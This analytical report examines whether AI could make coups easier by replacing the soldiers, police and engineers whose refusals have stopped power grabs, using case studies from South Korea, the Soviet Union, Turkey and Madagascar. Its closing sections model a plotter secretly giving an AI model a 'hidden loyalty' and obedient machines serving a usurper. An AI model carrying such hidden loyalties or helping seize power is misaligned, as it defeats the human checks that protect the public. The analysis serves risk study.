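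Motives may seem unimportant partly because researchers have measured them badly. *The Frightful Inadequacy of Most of the Statistics* criticizes earlier work by Collier and Hoeffler. Hendrickson (2015), in *Parsing the Relationship Between Coup Attempts and Civil Conflict Onsets*, reviews doubts about using ethnic diversity to measure ethnic tension. A diverse country may have many small groups, none of them able to oppress the others. Studies that instead measure whether one group dominates or excludes the rest do find a link with civil war.

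The hypothesis may not hold for officers even if it is right about rebels. A rebel leader has to create an army, while a general already commands one. If the means are rare among rebels and common among generals, differences in means will explain more about who starts a civil war than about who stages a coup. The head of an AI company, who has no troops, is more like the rebel in this respect.

Collier and colleagues also mention research by Jeremy Weinstein on how opportunity changes the makeup of a rebel movement. Where there is plenty to loot, recruits who want loot gradually take over, whatever the movement's original aims. Something similar could happen in a government or company whose top job came with control of an obedient army. The job would attract ambitious people, even if nobody already there became more ambitious.

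### Armies that replaced soldiers with vehicles

Coup attempts fell from 123 in the 1960s to 22 in the 2010s, and over the same decades armies generally acquired more tanks and other armored vehicles per soldier. Choulis and colleagues studied whether the two trends are connected. Mechanization is the closest precedent for military AI in the coup statistics, because it also lets an army become more powerful with fewer people.

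The study measured mechanization as the number of armored vehicles per 100 ground combat soldiers. Its data cover 6,153 country-years (one country in one year) from 1979 to 2019. At least one coup attempt took place in 155 of them, or 2.5 percent.

More mechanized armies attempted fewer coups. Choulis and colleagues estimated the yearly risk of an attempt at 3.5 percent for an army with no armored vehicles, 1.8 percent for one with about three vehicles per 100 soldiers, a level that a quarter of the observations exceed, and about 0.6 percent at the highest level of mechanization. These estimates account for differences in wealth, military spending, type of government and recent conflict. Powell had found a similar but less certain pattern in data that ended in 2001, with 31 percent fewer attempts at the 80th percentile of mechanization than at the 20th. Neither study found that vehicles changed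 the chance that an attempt would succeed.

More vehicles have not meant more coups, which is surprising if firepower is all that matters. Tanks help to win battles, and they have helped in some coups too. In 1967 Greek tanks occupied the ministries in Athens and nobody had the means to resist. In 1973 Chilean tanks shelled the presidential palace after Salvador Allende refused to surrender.

Vehicles might also keep officers content. The political scientist Samuel Huntington advised new democracies to give their soldiers "toys" such as tanks and aircraft to please them and keep them busy. Powell's dissertation treats mechanization as a benefit of this kind, which lowers the disposition to attempt a coup. Choulis and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because mechanized armies made fewer coup attempts even when military spending was the same. But two armies with equal budgets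 can spend them differently, and officers might prefer the one with more tanks.

Choulis and colleagues put more weight on the fear of fighting one's own side. Officers can rarely be sure that the rest of the army will stand aside, and a clash between tank units does far more damage than one between men with rifles. Rebel and loyal armored units fought in several Turkish cities in 2016, with many casualties. In Kabul in 1990, heavy fighting broke out between a tank brigade that had joined a coup and a police force with armored vehicles.

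Tanks can also spoil a plot in more practical ways. Armies usually keep them outside the capital, so plotters have to drive them in along roads where people will notice. When plotters in Ghana attacked the president's residence in 1966, they used infantry to avoid detection. Civilians in Turkey kept many tanks from leaving their bases. Officers also tend to know how many vehicles each unit has, which makes it harder for a weak group to pretend it has already won.

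In the decision rule, a bloodier failure raises the threshold, while a lost surprise or a failed bluff lowers the chance of success. If vehicles mainly raised the threshold, only plotters with better odds would still try, so a larger share of attempts should succeed. If vehicles mainly lowered the chance of success, some plotters would give up, but the success rate among the rest might not change much. The unchanged success rate fits the second explanation slightly better, which would mean that vehicles on balance made armies less able to stage coups. But with so few attempts, a moderate change in the success rate could easily go undetected.

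### Taking away the crews

Autonomous weapons would replace even more soldiers, but they might not restrain plotters as tanks seem to have done. A general with the same values as the official in the first worked example (V = 100, L = 100 and S = 20) has a threshold of 60 percent, and will attempt a coup if the chance of success is 62 percent. Suppose the army then buys tanks, which raise the chance of success to 68 percent, but the prospect of a tank battle between comrades doubles the loss from failure to 200. The threshold rises to (20 + 200)/(100 + 200), or 73 percent, and the general stays loyal.

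If the same vehicles could fight without crews, the general might no longer fear killing fellow soldiers. The loss would then return to 100 and the threshold to 60 percent, so the general would attempt the coup even though the weapons were no more powerful than before.

The loss might not fall that far. A battle between robots in a capital could still kill thousands of civilians and destroy the forces that protect the country from its neighbors. Officers who cared about either harm would hesitate for the same reason as officers with tanks.

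A plotter with autonomous machines also wouldn't have to worry about crews refusing orders or about being seen on the way into the capital. The plotter could take control of a machine already guarding the palace by installing new software or changing who may give it orders.

Officers can count tanks, but they might not be able to tell whose orders a machine would follow. A plotter could then claim to control the army's machines, and nobody could quickly check. The same uncertainty could deter a plotter, because someone else might secretly control the machines.

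Speed might also matter. Choulis and colleagues think tanks tend to produce standoffs, in which the plotters often back down to avoid a massacre. They see no sign that mechanization gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. Machines that could seize every key building within minutes might create such an advantage, which would give rivals who feared each other more reason to hurry.

The most important difference between armored vehicles and autonomous weapons may be who commands them. Choulis and colleagues note that armies normally spread armored vehicles among many units, partly so that none can dominate the others. A plotter therefore has to expect opposition from people with similar weapons. An army could divide control of autonomous weapons in the same way, but it could also put them all under one headquarters, or even one person.

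More machines would probably still mean fewer coups if several commanders each controlled some of them, officers could check whom the machines obeyed, and a clash would destroy things the plotters valued. But more machines could mean more coups if one person controlled most of them and could use them without anyone's help, because that person would have better odds of success and less to fear from failure.

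An army whose drones still need many human operators is much closer to a tank army than to a fully autonomous one. The first stages of automation could therefore make coups rarer, as mechanization seems to have done, but later stages could make them more likely. A government that saw the risk fall at first might wrongly conclude that automation was safe and give machines the remaining human jobs.

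### What a country-year leaves out

Rich and stable countries tend to buy more armored vehicles, and they would have few coups anyway. Choulis and colleagues controlled for many such differences, and their result held when they left out very mechanized countries with little risk of a coup, such as the United States. But a country's level of mechanization changes slowly, so it is hard to compare a country with itself over time. The estimate therefore rests largely on comparisons between countries, which may differ in ways nobody has measured.

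Hendrickson's work suggests that such unmeasured differences matter. She estimated Powell's model of coup attempts jointly with a model of civil conflict and found that the unobserved factors that made coup attempts more likely also made civil conflict more likely. If those factors are also related to how a country equips its army, they may account for some of the effect that researchers attribute to tanks.

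Loyalty may also lead to mechanization rather than result from it. A ruler who trusts the generals can safely buy them tanks, while one who fears them may keep the army weak, as in the guardianship models. Choulis and colleagues used a model that allows for influence in both directions and still found that mechanization reduced coup attempts, but such models rely on assumptions that are hard to check.

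Country-year data also don't show who controls the weapons within a country. Suppose two countries each have three armored vehicles per 100 soldiers. In one, ten brigades share them equally, and in the other, a single brigade near the palace has most of them. The data would show the same level of mechanization for both, even though the commander of that brigade has far more power than any commander in the first country. Choulis and colleagues had no figures on how armies distribute vehicles among their units. A lack of distribution figures would be a more serious problem with AI, because a president, a general and a company head in the same country could have very different access to it.

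None of these data include a coup that relied on advanced AI, and extending the trend from tanks to robots would mean extrapolating far beyond the armies researchers have studied. The estimates describe what happens as an army goes from no vehicles to a few per 100 soldiers, a ratio that can't be calculated for an army with no soldiers.

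## Seizures that failed or succeeded on the choices of people in the chain of command

Case histories can sometimes show whether a particular colonel stalled one night and whether it mattered, which national statistics can't. If human refusal stops many would-be usurpers, there should be cases where people wanted power enough to try for it, gave the necessary orders and failed because others didn't carry them out. South Korea in 2024 and the Soviet Union in 1991 come close to this. Turkey in 2016 fits less well, because many soldiers there obeyed the plotters.

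### South Korea, December 2024

Yoon Suk Yeol was president of South Korea, a rich country and a democracy since 1987, and the opposition controlled parliament. He seems to have wanted martial law well before he declared it. In December 2026 the Seoul High Court found that he had approved drone flights into North Korea, hoping to provoke a response that would justify martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

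South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on December 3, 2024. Parliament can end martial law by a majority vote, so Yoon had to stop its members from meeting. He needed police to close the gates, pilots and soldiers to take the building, and teams to arrest leading politicians. He also wanted the servers of the National Election Commission. Roughly 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances to parliament, and more than 200 soldiers followed around midnight, according to ICONnect, a blog on constitutional law.

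*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled the airspace over Seoul, refused three times to let the helicopters carrying troops through because nobody would clearly state their purpose. His refusals delayed the troops by 40 minutes, while lawmakers were still making their way into the building. All seven legal officers of the military's counterintelligence command objected to seizing the election servers, and the legal director of one army corps persuaded it to keep its troops back.

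Yoon telephoned the head of the special forces, Kwak Jong-keun, and told him to break down the doors of the chamber and drag the lawmakers out before enough of them had arrived to vote. Kwak's field commanders reported that they couldn't proceed, and he halted them, according to The Korea Times (2024). Yoon also called the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, six times to demand arrests, according to an indictment described in Asiae's *Yoon "Arrest Chief Cho, Member of National Assembly"*. Cho later testified that he had already decided not to make them, fnnews (2025) reported. Parliament voted to end martial law shortly after 1 a.m., and the cabinet lifted it before dawn.

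Police and soldiers obeyed orders to move, surround and block, but most balked at using force against elected politicians.

In *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, the law professor Nohyun Kwak (2025) credits the citizens who rushed to parliament, the lawmakers who climbed its walls and the members of both main parties who voted against Yoon, as well as the unenthusiastic troops, with stopping him. Yoon had also sent a small force to a large building that thousands of people were coming to defend. A bigger and better-briefed force might have reached the chamber before the vote even if some of its officers had stalled.

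### What the courts made of the refusals

Three days after the declaration, Kwak Jong-keun said publicly that he had defied a clearly illegal order (Bloomberg, *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers*, 2024). In September 2026 a court sentenced him to nine years in prison, finding that he had played the leading part in sending the special forces to parliament and trying to stop the vote. The court gave him credit for helping investigators. Choi (2026) reports in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* (roughly, "martial-law commanders all get prison") that four other commanders received between 10 and 18 years.

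The police chief received 12 years in prison, according to *Former President Yoon Suk Yeol Sentenced to Life Imprisonment for Leading Insurrection* (2026). His officers had kept lawmakers out, though he may have declined to arrest anyone. Yoon received a life sentence in the same trial and has appealed.

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun's case is harder. He became famous for telling his troops to wait at a bridge instead of crossing to parliament, and the defense ministry gave him a medal for it in 2025. The first special prosecutor treated his conduct as passive or as a refusal and didn't charge him. Asiae's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that a second special prosecutor indicted him in August 2026. Investigators had found evidence that he first passed on the order to remove lawmakers, telling his men to leave their guns in the vehicles and take batons. Herald Corp's *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection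 charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports that he told them to stay at the bridge at around 1 a.m., which is about when parliament voted. He may have kept his troops out of parliament because of his conscience, or because he saw that the attempt was failing.

These verdicts undercut the idea that generals stood up to the president, but they support a more modest claim about their subordinates, much of whose refusal that night consisted of doing their jobs slowly. When the court sentenced Lee Jin-woo, who commanded the troops defending the capital, it counted the lack of violence in his favor but attributed it to the passivity of his field commanders and soldiers and to the resistance of citizens.

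### The Soviet Union, August 1991

The men who tried to replace Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 had much stronger positions than most plotters. They included the vice president, the prime minister, the defense minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. On August 20 Gorbachev was due to sign a treaty that would have handed much of the central government's power to the Soviet republics. The plotters also had a personal reason to act before then. By several participants' accounts, the KGB had recorded Gorbachev discussing which of them to dismiss once the treaty was signed. On August 18 they confined him to his holiday home in Crimea, and the next morning they declared a state of emergency and sent hundreds of tanks into Moscow.

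The plotters still needed someone to deal with Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, who climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament building and called for resistance. Two sets of leaders now claimed the right to command the officers. In *Politics and the Russian Army*, Taylor calls such situations military arbitration, and points out that an army staying in its barracks can affect who rules as much as leaving them.

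The decisive refusals came on the night of August 20. The plotters wanted the KGB's Alpha commandos to storm the parliament building, supported by paratroopers and interior ministry troops. Alpha's officers saw the crowd outside, expected a massacre and refused to go. The commander of the airborne forces stalled while keeping in touch with Yeltsin's side, and the head of the air force opposed the attack. Three young men died that night in a clash with armored vehicles nearby, and the next morning the defense minister ordered the troops out of the city.

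The plotters had also made elementary mistakes. They didn't arrest Yeltsin on the first morning, when commandos were close to his country house, and they left him with working telephones. The vice president's hands shook at a televised press conference, which did not help convince officers that the new government was in control.

Their disposition also had a weakness. They wanted to take power, but none of them seemed willing to take responsibility for a written order to kill civilians. Alpha's officers had reason to fear being blamed if the attack went badly. The failure came from hesitation at the top as well as a lack of obedient soldiers.

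### Turkey, July 2016

The Turkish government blamed the coup attempt of July 15, 2016, on officers loyal to the exiled cleric Fethullah Gülen, who denied any involvement. Many of the plotters had reason to hurry because they expected the army's annual promotions board, due to meet within weeks, to dismiss officers suspected of links to Gülen.

The plotters in Turkey's 2016 coup attempt needed pilots, tank crews and commandos, and they wanted the chief of the general staff to endorse them so that the rest of the army would follow. The general staff later counted only 8,651 participants, about 1.5 percent of the armed forces.

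The plotters began losing cooperation before the coup started. That afternoon an army pilot told the intelligence service that he had orders to help abduct its chief. The plotters had planned to start at 3 a.m. but had to move that evening, when the streets were full and most politicians were awake. They captured the chief of the general staff, but he refused to endorse them. The commander of the First Army, based in Istanbul, announced on television that only a small group was involved. At special forces headquarters in Ankara, a sergeant named Ömer Halisdemir shot dead the rebel general who had come to take command, and the general's men then killed Halisdemir.

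Yet many soldiers did obey the plotters. Pilots bombed parliament, and troops fired on crowds from helicopters and tanks. About 250 people died, not counting the plotters. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had left his hotel before the commandos sent after him arrived, and he asked people to come out into the streets in a video call to a television station. Police officers and loyal troops then fought the rebels. The plotters had enough soldiers willing to kill, but they couldn't convince the other 98.5 percent of the armed forces that they had won.

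This looks like a failed bluff of the kind Singh describes. It also shows how informers protect governments, since one pilot's tip deprived the plotters of several hours of darkness.

### Replacing the people with machines

Suppose Yoon had commanded machines that could do the physical work of his soldiers and police and would obey him without question. The table goes through his attempt in order. The last column is necessarily a judgment.

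| What Yoon needed | What people did | With obedient machines |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers' support for the decree | The prime minister pressed them to sign | No change |
| Troops flown to parliament | A colonel delayed them by 40 minutes | Probably no delay, if airspace control was automated too |
| Closed gates | Police obeyed, but lawmakers climbed the walls | A tighter cordon, with some lawmakers perhaps still getting in |
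| An empty chamber | Field commanders wouldn't go further | The machines clear it |
| The election servers | Lawyers objected and soldiers stalled | The machines take them |
| Acceptance by the country | The attempt ended too soon to tell | Little change at first |

The machines would most likely have stopped the vote, so of the three cases, this one most clearly supports the idea that people's refusal to obey left the seizure's leaders unable to complete it. Speed matters here as well as obedience, because forty minutes would have been enough to decide who reached the chamber first.

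Stopping the vote wouldn't have made Yoon secure, though. He would still have faced judges, civil servants, strikes, falling markets and an alarmed United States. Even that night, getting ministers to sign the decree was a problem, and robots could not have signed for them. Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026) reports that South Korea's Supreme Court treated the prime minister's efforts to get those signatures as participation in the insurrection, though it sent his case back to a lower court.

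Suppose, for illustration, that Yoon had a 20 percent chance of stopping the vote with human troops and a 90 percent chance with machines, and that in either case, if he stopped it, he had a 40 percent chance of staying in power through the following months. Machines would have raised his overall chance of success from 8 to 36 percent, a large gain, but he would still probably have failed. To do better, he would have needed machines that could replace officials and workers as well as soldiers, or most of the country to accept what he had done.

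Obedient machines would also have helped Yoon after his attempt failed. One of his convictions was for using presidential security forces to resist arrest (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). The guards turned investigators away in early January 2025, but most stood aside when the investigators returned twelve days later, whereas obedient machines would have kept blocking them.

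A president with such machines would also have less need for a pretext, because the machines would surround a parliament without being given a reason, although the public would still want one. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that leaders who dismantle checks on their power normally have to find justifications that their supporters can rally behind. Yoon apparently thought he needed a crisis with North Korea to provide one.

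The Soviet case is less clear. Machines controlled by the defense minister could have arrested Yeltsin on the first morning and stormed the parliament building without Alpha's help. But they would have had to follow the defense minister's orders over Gorbachev's, and somebody would still have had to give the order. Machines might have made that easier, because no commander could have demanded the order in writing, or harder, because the coup's leaders could not have hoped to blame whoever carried it out.

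The outcome in Turkey would have depended almost entirely on who controlled the machines. If they had obeyed the president, rebel officers would have had very little to seize, which is the shift from officers to commanders described earlier. If the plotters had secretly controlled 1.5 percent of them, no pilot would have given the plan away, and the attack could have started at 3 a.m. as intended. The plotters might then have captured Erdoğan in his bed. Whether the coup then succeeded would have depended on what the other 98.5 percent did when nobody was clearly in charge.

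### When refusal becomes a coup: Madagascar, October 2025

In these three cases, people who held back helped keep a government or a parliament in place, but in Madagascar they brought down a president. Young people began protesting in September 2025 about water and power cuts, and the United Nations reported that at least 22 people died in the first days. On October 11, soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit that handles personnel and administration, released a video urging the security forces not to fire on the protesters, then joined the crowds in the capital. The next day the unit announced that it was in command of the armed forces, and President Andry Rajoelina fled.

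On October 14 parliament voted to impeach Rajoelina, and Colonel Michael Randrianirina of CAPSAT declared that the army was taking power. He became president three days later. He denied that it was a coup, and the constitutional court endorsed him, but the takeover meets Powell and Thyne's test for a successful coup. An earlier CAPSAT mutiny, in 2009, had helped bring Rajoelina to power.

Rajoelina needed soldiers to protect him, but those soldiers had their own political aims. If he had commanded an army of obedient machines, there would have been no mutiny. He would probably have stayed in office, and more protesters might have died. Automating an army would remove both a source of coup attempts and a check on rulers. A forecaster who counted only the refusals that AI would eliminate would overstate how much AI adds to the total number of coup attempts.

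Ability and disposition are unusually hard to separate in this case. Randrianirina had spent several months in detention over an alleged mutiny plot, so he may have wanted for years to remove Rajoelina and finally seen a chance. Other soldiers may have wanted only to avoid shooting their neighbors, and found within days that nobody could stop them from taking power.

### Remembered refusals and forgotten obedience

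The refusals in Seoul and Moscow may not be typical. In *Securing the State*, Kelley (2018) studies armies ordered to put down their own people. Soldiers obeyed in China and Venezuela in 1989 and in Bahrain in 2011. They disobeyed in Bangladesh in 1990, Serbia in 2000, Argentina in 2001 and Tunisia in 2011. Most of these orders were meant to protect a ruler from protests, not to overturn a constitution, and a list of examples can't establish how frequently soldiers obey. But the cases show that a ruler who relies on human soldiers can often find enough who will obey.

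China also shows that a single refusal may achieve little. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the armies ordered into Beijing, refused to lead it against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and the army went in. In South Korea, so many people stalled in so many places that Yoon had no time to replace them. Officials who stall an illegal order are much more likely to succeed if the plan depends on speed.

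People's accounts of why they refused deserve some suspicion. Alpha's officers gave their reasons after the Soviet plotters had lost, when having refused made them look good. Korean officers have been talking to prosecutors and judges with long prison terms at stake. Leaders have the same incentive to make their motives look better. The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026) reports that Yoon has maintained he declared martial law only to warn the opposition.

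Kelley reviews theories that explain soldiers' behavior by the army's own interests, its fear of splitting and its ties to the ruler. She argues instead that officers ordered to use repression mainly consider whether it would make the country safer or less safe. If she is right, an army might well obey a president who had created a convincing emergency. If North Korea had fired back at Yoon's drones, some of the officers who stalled in December might have gone ahead.

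Attempts that collapse in public leave behind trials, memoirs and video, so we shouldn't treat these cases as a fair sample or use them to estimate what share of all would-be usurpers were stopped because people refused to cooperate. Taylor makes a related complaint about research on military intervention, much of which looks only at coups and ignores the times when armies stayed out of politics.

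These cases show that a leader in a rich democracy can be disposed to seize power but lack the ability. Yoon had months to reconsider, a good deal to lose and no prospect of the enormous gains that AI might offer, and he still tried. Like the Soviet plotters, he seems to have wrongly assumed that enough soldiers would follow his orders.

More cautious leaders would have foreseen the refusals and never given the order. If they had machines whose obedience they could test in advance, they would no longer have to guess whether officers would obey, and some might go ahead.

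## What deployed surveillance, weapons and AI workers show so far

No leader yet has machines that could have cleared South Korea's parliament. But governments already use AI for some of the work of informers and police, armies use it to guide weapons, and AI companies use it to build more AI. These systems give a first idea of how far AI has replaced the people needed to seize power.

### Cameras, informers and protest

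Watching a whole population once took a large staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had roughly 90,000 full-time employees and well over 170,000 informers in a country of about 16 million people. Any of them could lie, leak or quietly stop trying. Cameras and software don't do these things, and researchers have closely studied the effects of using them in China.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether facial recognition helps Chinese officials control unrest. According to MIT News, they used almost 3 million government procurement contracts and news records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area, and these purchases reduced later unrest.

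Beraja and colleagues found that weather that makes protests more likely led to less unrest in places that had invested heavily in facial recognition than it did elsewhere. They used weather because it doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Officials buy cameras where they expect trouble, so simply comparing unrest in places with more and fewer cameras could make the cameras look useless. Even the weather comparison can't fully separate the effect of the software from that of everything else those governments did at the time, such as installing sharper cameras.

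Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, looked at how rulers use the information they get from surveillance. A ruler who can't identify opponents has to keep the whole population fairly content, while one who can may arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu tested this by comparing changes in Chinese counties after they acquired digital surveillance with changes in other counties over the same period. Surveillance led to more spending on public security, more arrests of political activists and fewer public goods.

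AI has taken over part of the informer's job of finding out who is a threat, but much less of the police officer's job of doing something about it. Arrests rose in Xu's counties, but officers still had to make them. *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, by Deng, Demes and Chen, describes a government that merges digital technology with grassroots organizations, which still depend on people. Someone ordered to detain a member of parliament could stall, as South Korea's police chief says he did.

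Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* that pervasive monitoring in China makes ordinary people more compliant in daily life, but that the effect weakens as they get used to being monitored and revise their estimate of the risk.

### Surviving protests and surviving plots

In *The Digital Dictators*, a 2020 essay in Foreign Affairs, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright combined a dataset covering 202 countries with a record of protests. They found that autocracies that used digital repression, such as internet shutdowns and online surveillance, faced a lower risk of protest. Of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year between 2000 and 2017, 37 collapsed, and the survivors had used more digital repression on average. This comparison does not establish that repression caused the longer survival, since rulers who are already secure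 may have more money and time to build systems for digital repression.

A ruler who stays in power may have deterred protesters, military officers or both. By the essay's count, coups ended only about 9 percent of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, while mass movements ended twice as many. That handful of coups is too small to show whether digital repression prevents them. Data on 81 authoritarian countries from 2000 to 2014 also link online disinformation to autocrats' survival, but survival is at best an indirect measure of plots that never became known.

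Surveillance is probably less effective against coup plotters than against protesters. Facial recognition is good at picking strangers out of a crowd, but officers who plot together usually know one another and have ordinary reasons to meet. Software that reads messages or tracks phones would help more, but officers who know about it can talk in person. Before the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, a pilot gave the crucial warning by reporting his own orders.

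Controlling protest still affects coups. Crowds helped stop Yoon, and Gassebner and colleagues found that strikes are associated with more coup attempts. A president whose surveillance cameras deter protest would therefore find a self-coup easier, and might also face fewer plots by officers who see unrest as a sign that the government is weak.

Xu's reasoning might apply to officers as well as citizens. A ruler who can't tell which officers are disloyal has a reason to pay all of them well, and Powell found that higher spending per soldier goes with fewer coup attempts. A ruler who could identify the disloyal ones through surveillance might dismiss them and cut everyone else's pay. The remaining officers would be less able to plot a coup but more disposed to try, and the ruler would be in serious danger if the surveillance failed.

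### Weapons that still have crews

In February 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei distinguished partially autonomous weapons, such as those in use in Ukraine, from fully autonomous ones, which select and attack targets with nobody involved (Amodei 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). In one common arrangement in Ukraine, a pilot picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it did not require a person to approve each strike.

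Weapons like these let fewer people do more damage, but people still have to load, launch and repair them. Drones are also poorly suited to much of what plotters need to do. Yoon wanted soldiers to drag lawmakers out of a room, and the Soviet plotters needed to arrest Yeltsin. A drone could have killed these people but not detained them, and a massacre might have turned the rest of the army against whoever ordered it.

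Detaining people would take something closer to a robot soldier. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models attempted ten household and light industrial tasks. They practiced each task five times, kept any notes and code they wrote, then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

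The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came next with 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But across 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and no model ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

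The 61 percent score doesn't measure how much of a soldier's job a robot could do, because nothing in the test fought back. A soldier clearing a parliament has to push through a crowd and restrain people without killing them, and a struggling person is much harder to handle than an object like a shirt. Real robots also break down and run out of power.

However, progress has been very fast. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot-control systems, tracks the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time. On five benchmarks, this share rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 percent in the next three months. Robots are still slow, and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. At the recent pace, the best system would complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot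 benchmark within a year, though three months is a short record for such a projection. Robots' clumsiness helps protect parliaments for now, but it would be unwise to rely on that for long.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

If machines replace soldiers, the companies that supply the machines may be among the few left who can refuse. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows what can happen when a supplier refuses.

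Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract barred the use of Anthropic's Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." Citing a later court opinion, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told it in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Amodei refused on February 26.

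President Trump then directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to a news report quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How to think about the Anthropic Pentagon dispute*. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, a label Amodei said the government had never before applied to an American company. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Reports also emerged that the Pentagon relied extensively on the company.

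Amodei argued that today's AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight such weapons can't exercise the judgment professional troops show every day. He also argued that surveillance law hasn't kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. But he accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that fully autonomous weapons may one day be critical to national defense.

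Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. It was asking only to use the model "for all lawful purposes", according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. On this view, the law already sets the limits and a supplier should not add its own. That is a reasonable position for an army, which can't plan a war around tools that might stop working when a company disapproves.

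In August a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI. But on September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of the company as a supply chain risk, made under a different law. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered authorized (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

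### How a supplier's refusal differs from a soldier's

Anthropic showed that a supplier can refuse a powerful government and survive. It lost government business, but its stock market debut that November was still a success. Most colonels who defied a defense minister would suffer greater lasting harm.

Anthropic's refusal delayed the government much less than the refusals in Seoul, which came while lawmakers were racing to vote. Anthropic refused contract terms long before anyone might have given an unlawful order, and the government had six months to find a replacement. Amodei also promised a smooth handover and offered to keep the models available in the meantime. That was responsible if the aim was to protect soldiers who depended on Claude, but it meant that the refusal caused no interruption.

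Competitors may also step in when a company refuses. Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI dealt separately with the Pentagon during the dispute. The general who refused to march on Tiananmen Square was just as easy to replace. A refusal by every leading company would be harder to get around, but the government has other means of pressure. Amodei said officials had threatened to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards by using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry.

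The appeals court's reasoning matters more for coups than the lost contract. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build AI that won't help someone seize power. An army could treat the same feature as a defect, because it can't be sure that a system built to refuse unlawful orders will obey all the lawful ones. If governments exclude suppliers who might build in refusals, they will tend to get more obedient machines, even if nobody involved intends a coup. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, which on paper would exclude a coup, but a contract term doesn't settle who decides what is lawful when a president and a parliament each claim to be in charge.

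The dispute suggests that a supplier has its best chance of preventing misuse before a government depends on a rival's product. It isn't evidence that anyone in the Pentagon wants to seize power, and we can learn little from it about what Anthropic would do if someone did.

### AI agents in place of researchers

Employees of OpenAI and Google published an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits and urging their own companies to hold to the same ones. Staff can pressure their employers only while they are needed, and AI companies are trying to automate much of their staff's work.

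OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, AI agents completed without human help 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) puts the success rate at 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The figures also leave out work that nobody gives to agents, so agents' share of all research is probably lower.

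Suppose a plotter needed 20 engineers to give a model a hidden loyalty. If AI agents could do 46 percent of the work, the plotter would still need about 11 engineers. If each engineer had a 5 percent chance of betraying the plot, the chance of keeping it secret would rise from 36 percent with 20 engineers to 57 percent with 11.

A survey of OpenAI's researchers suggests a similar saving. The median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). By that judgment, 12 people with agents are at least as useful as 20 without them. This would help a plotter considerably, but a company head would still have to tell at least one employee to carry out the whole project. Davidson and colleagues fear that it might become possible to do so without telling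 any.

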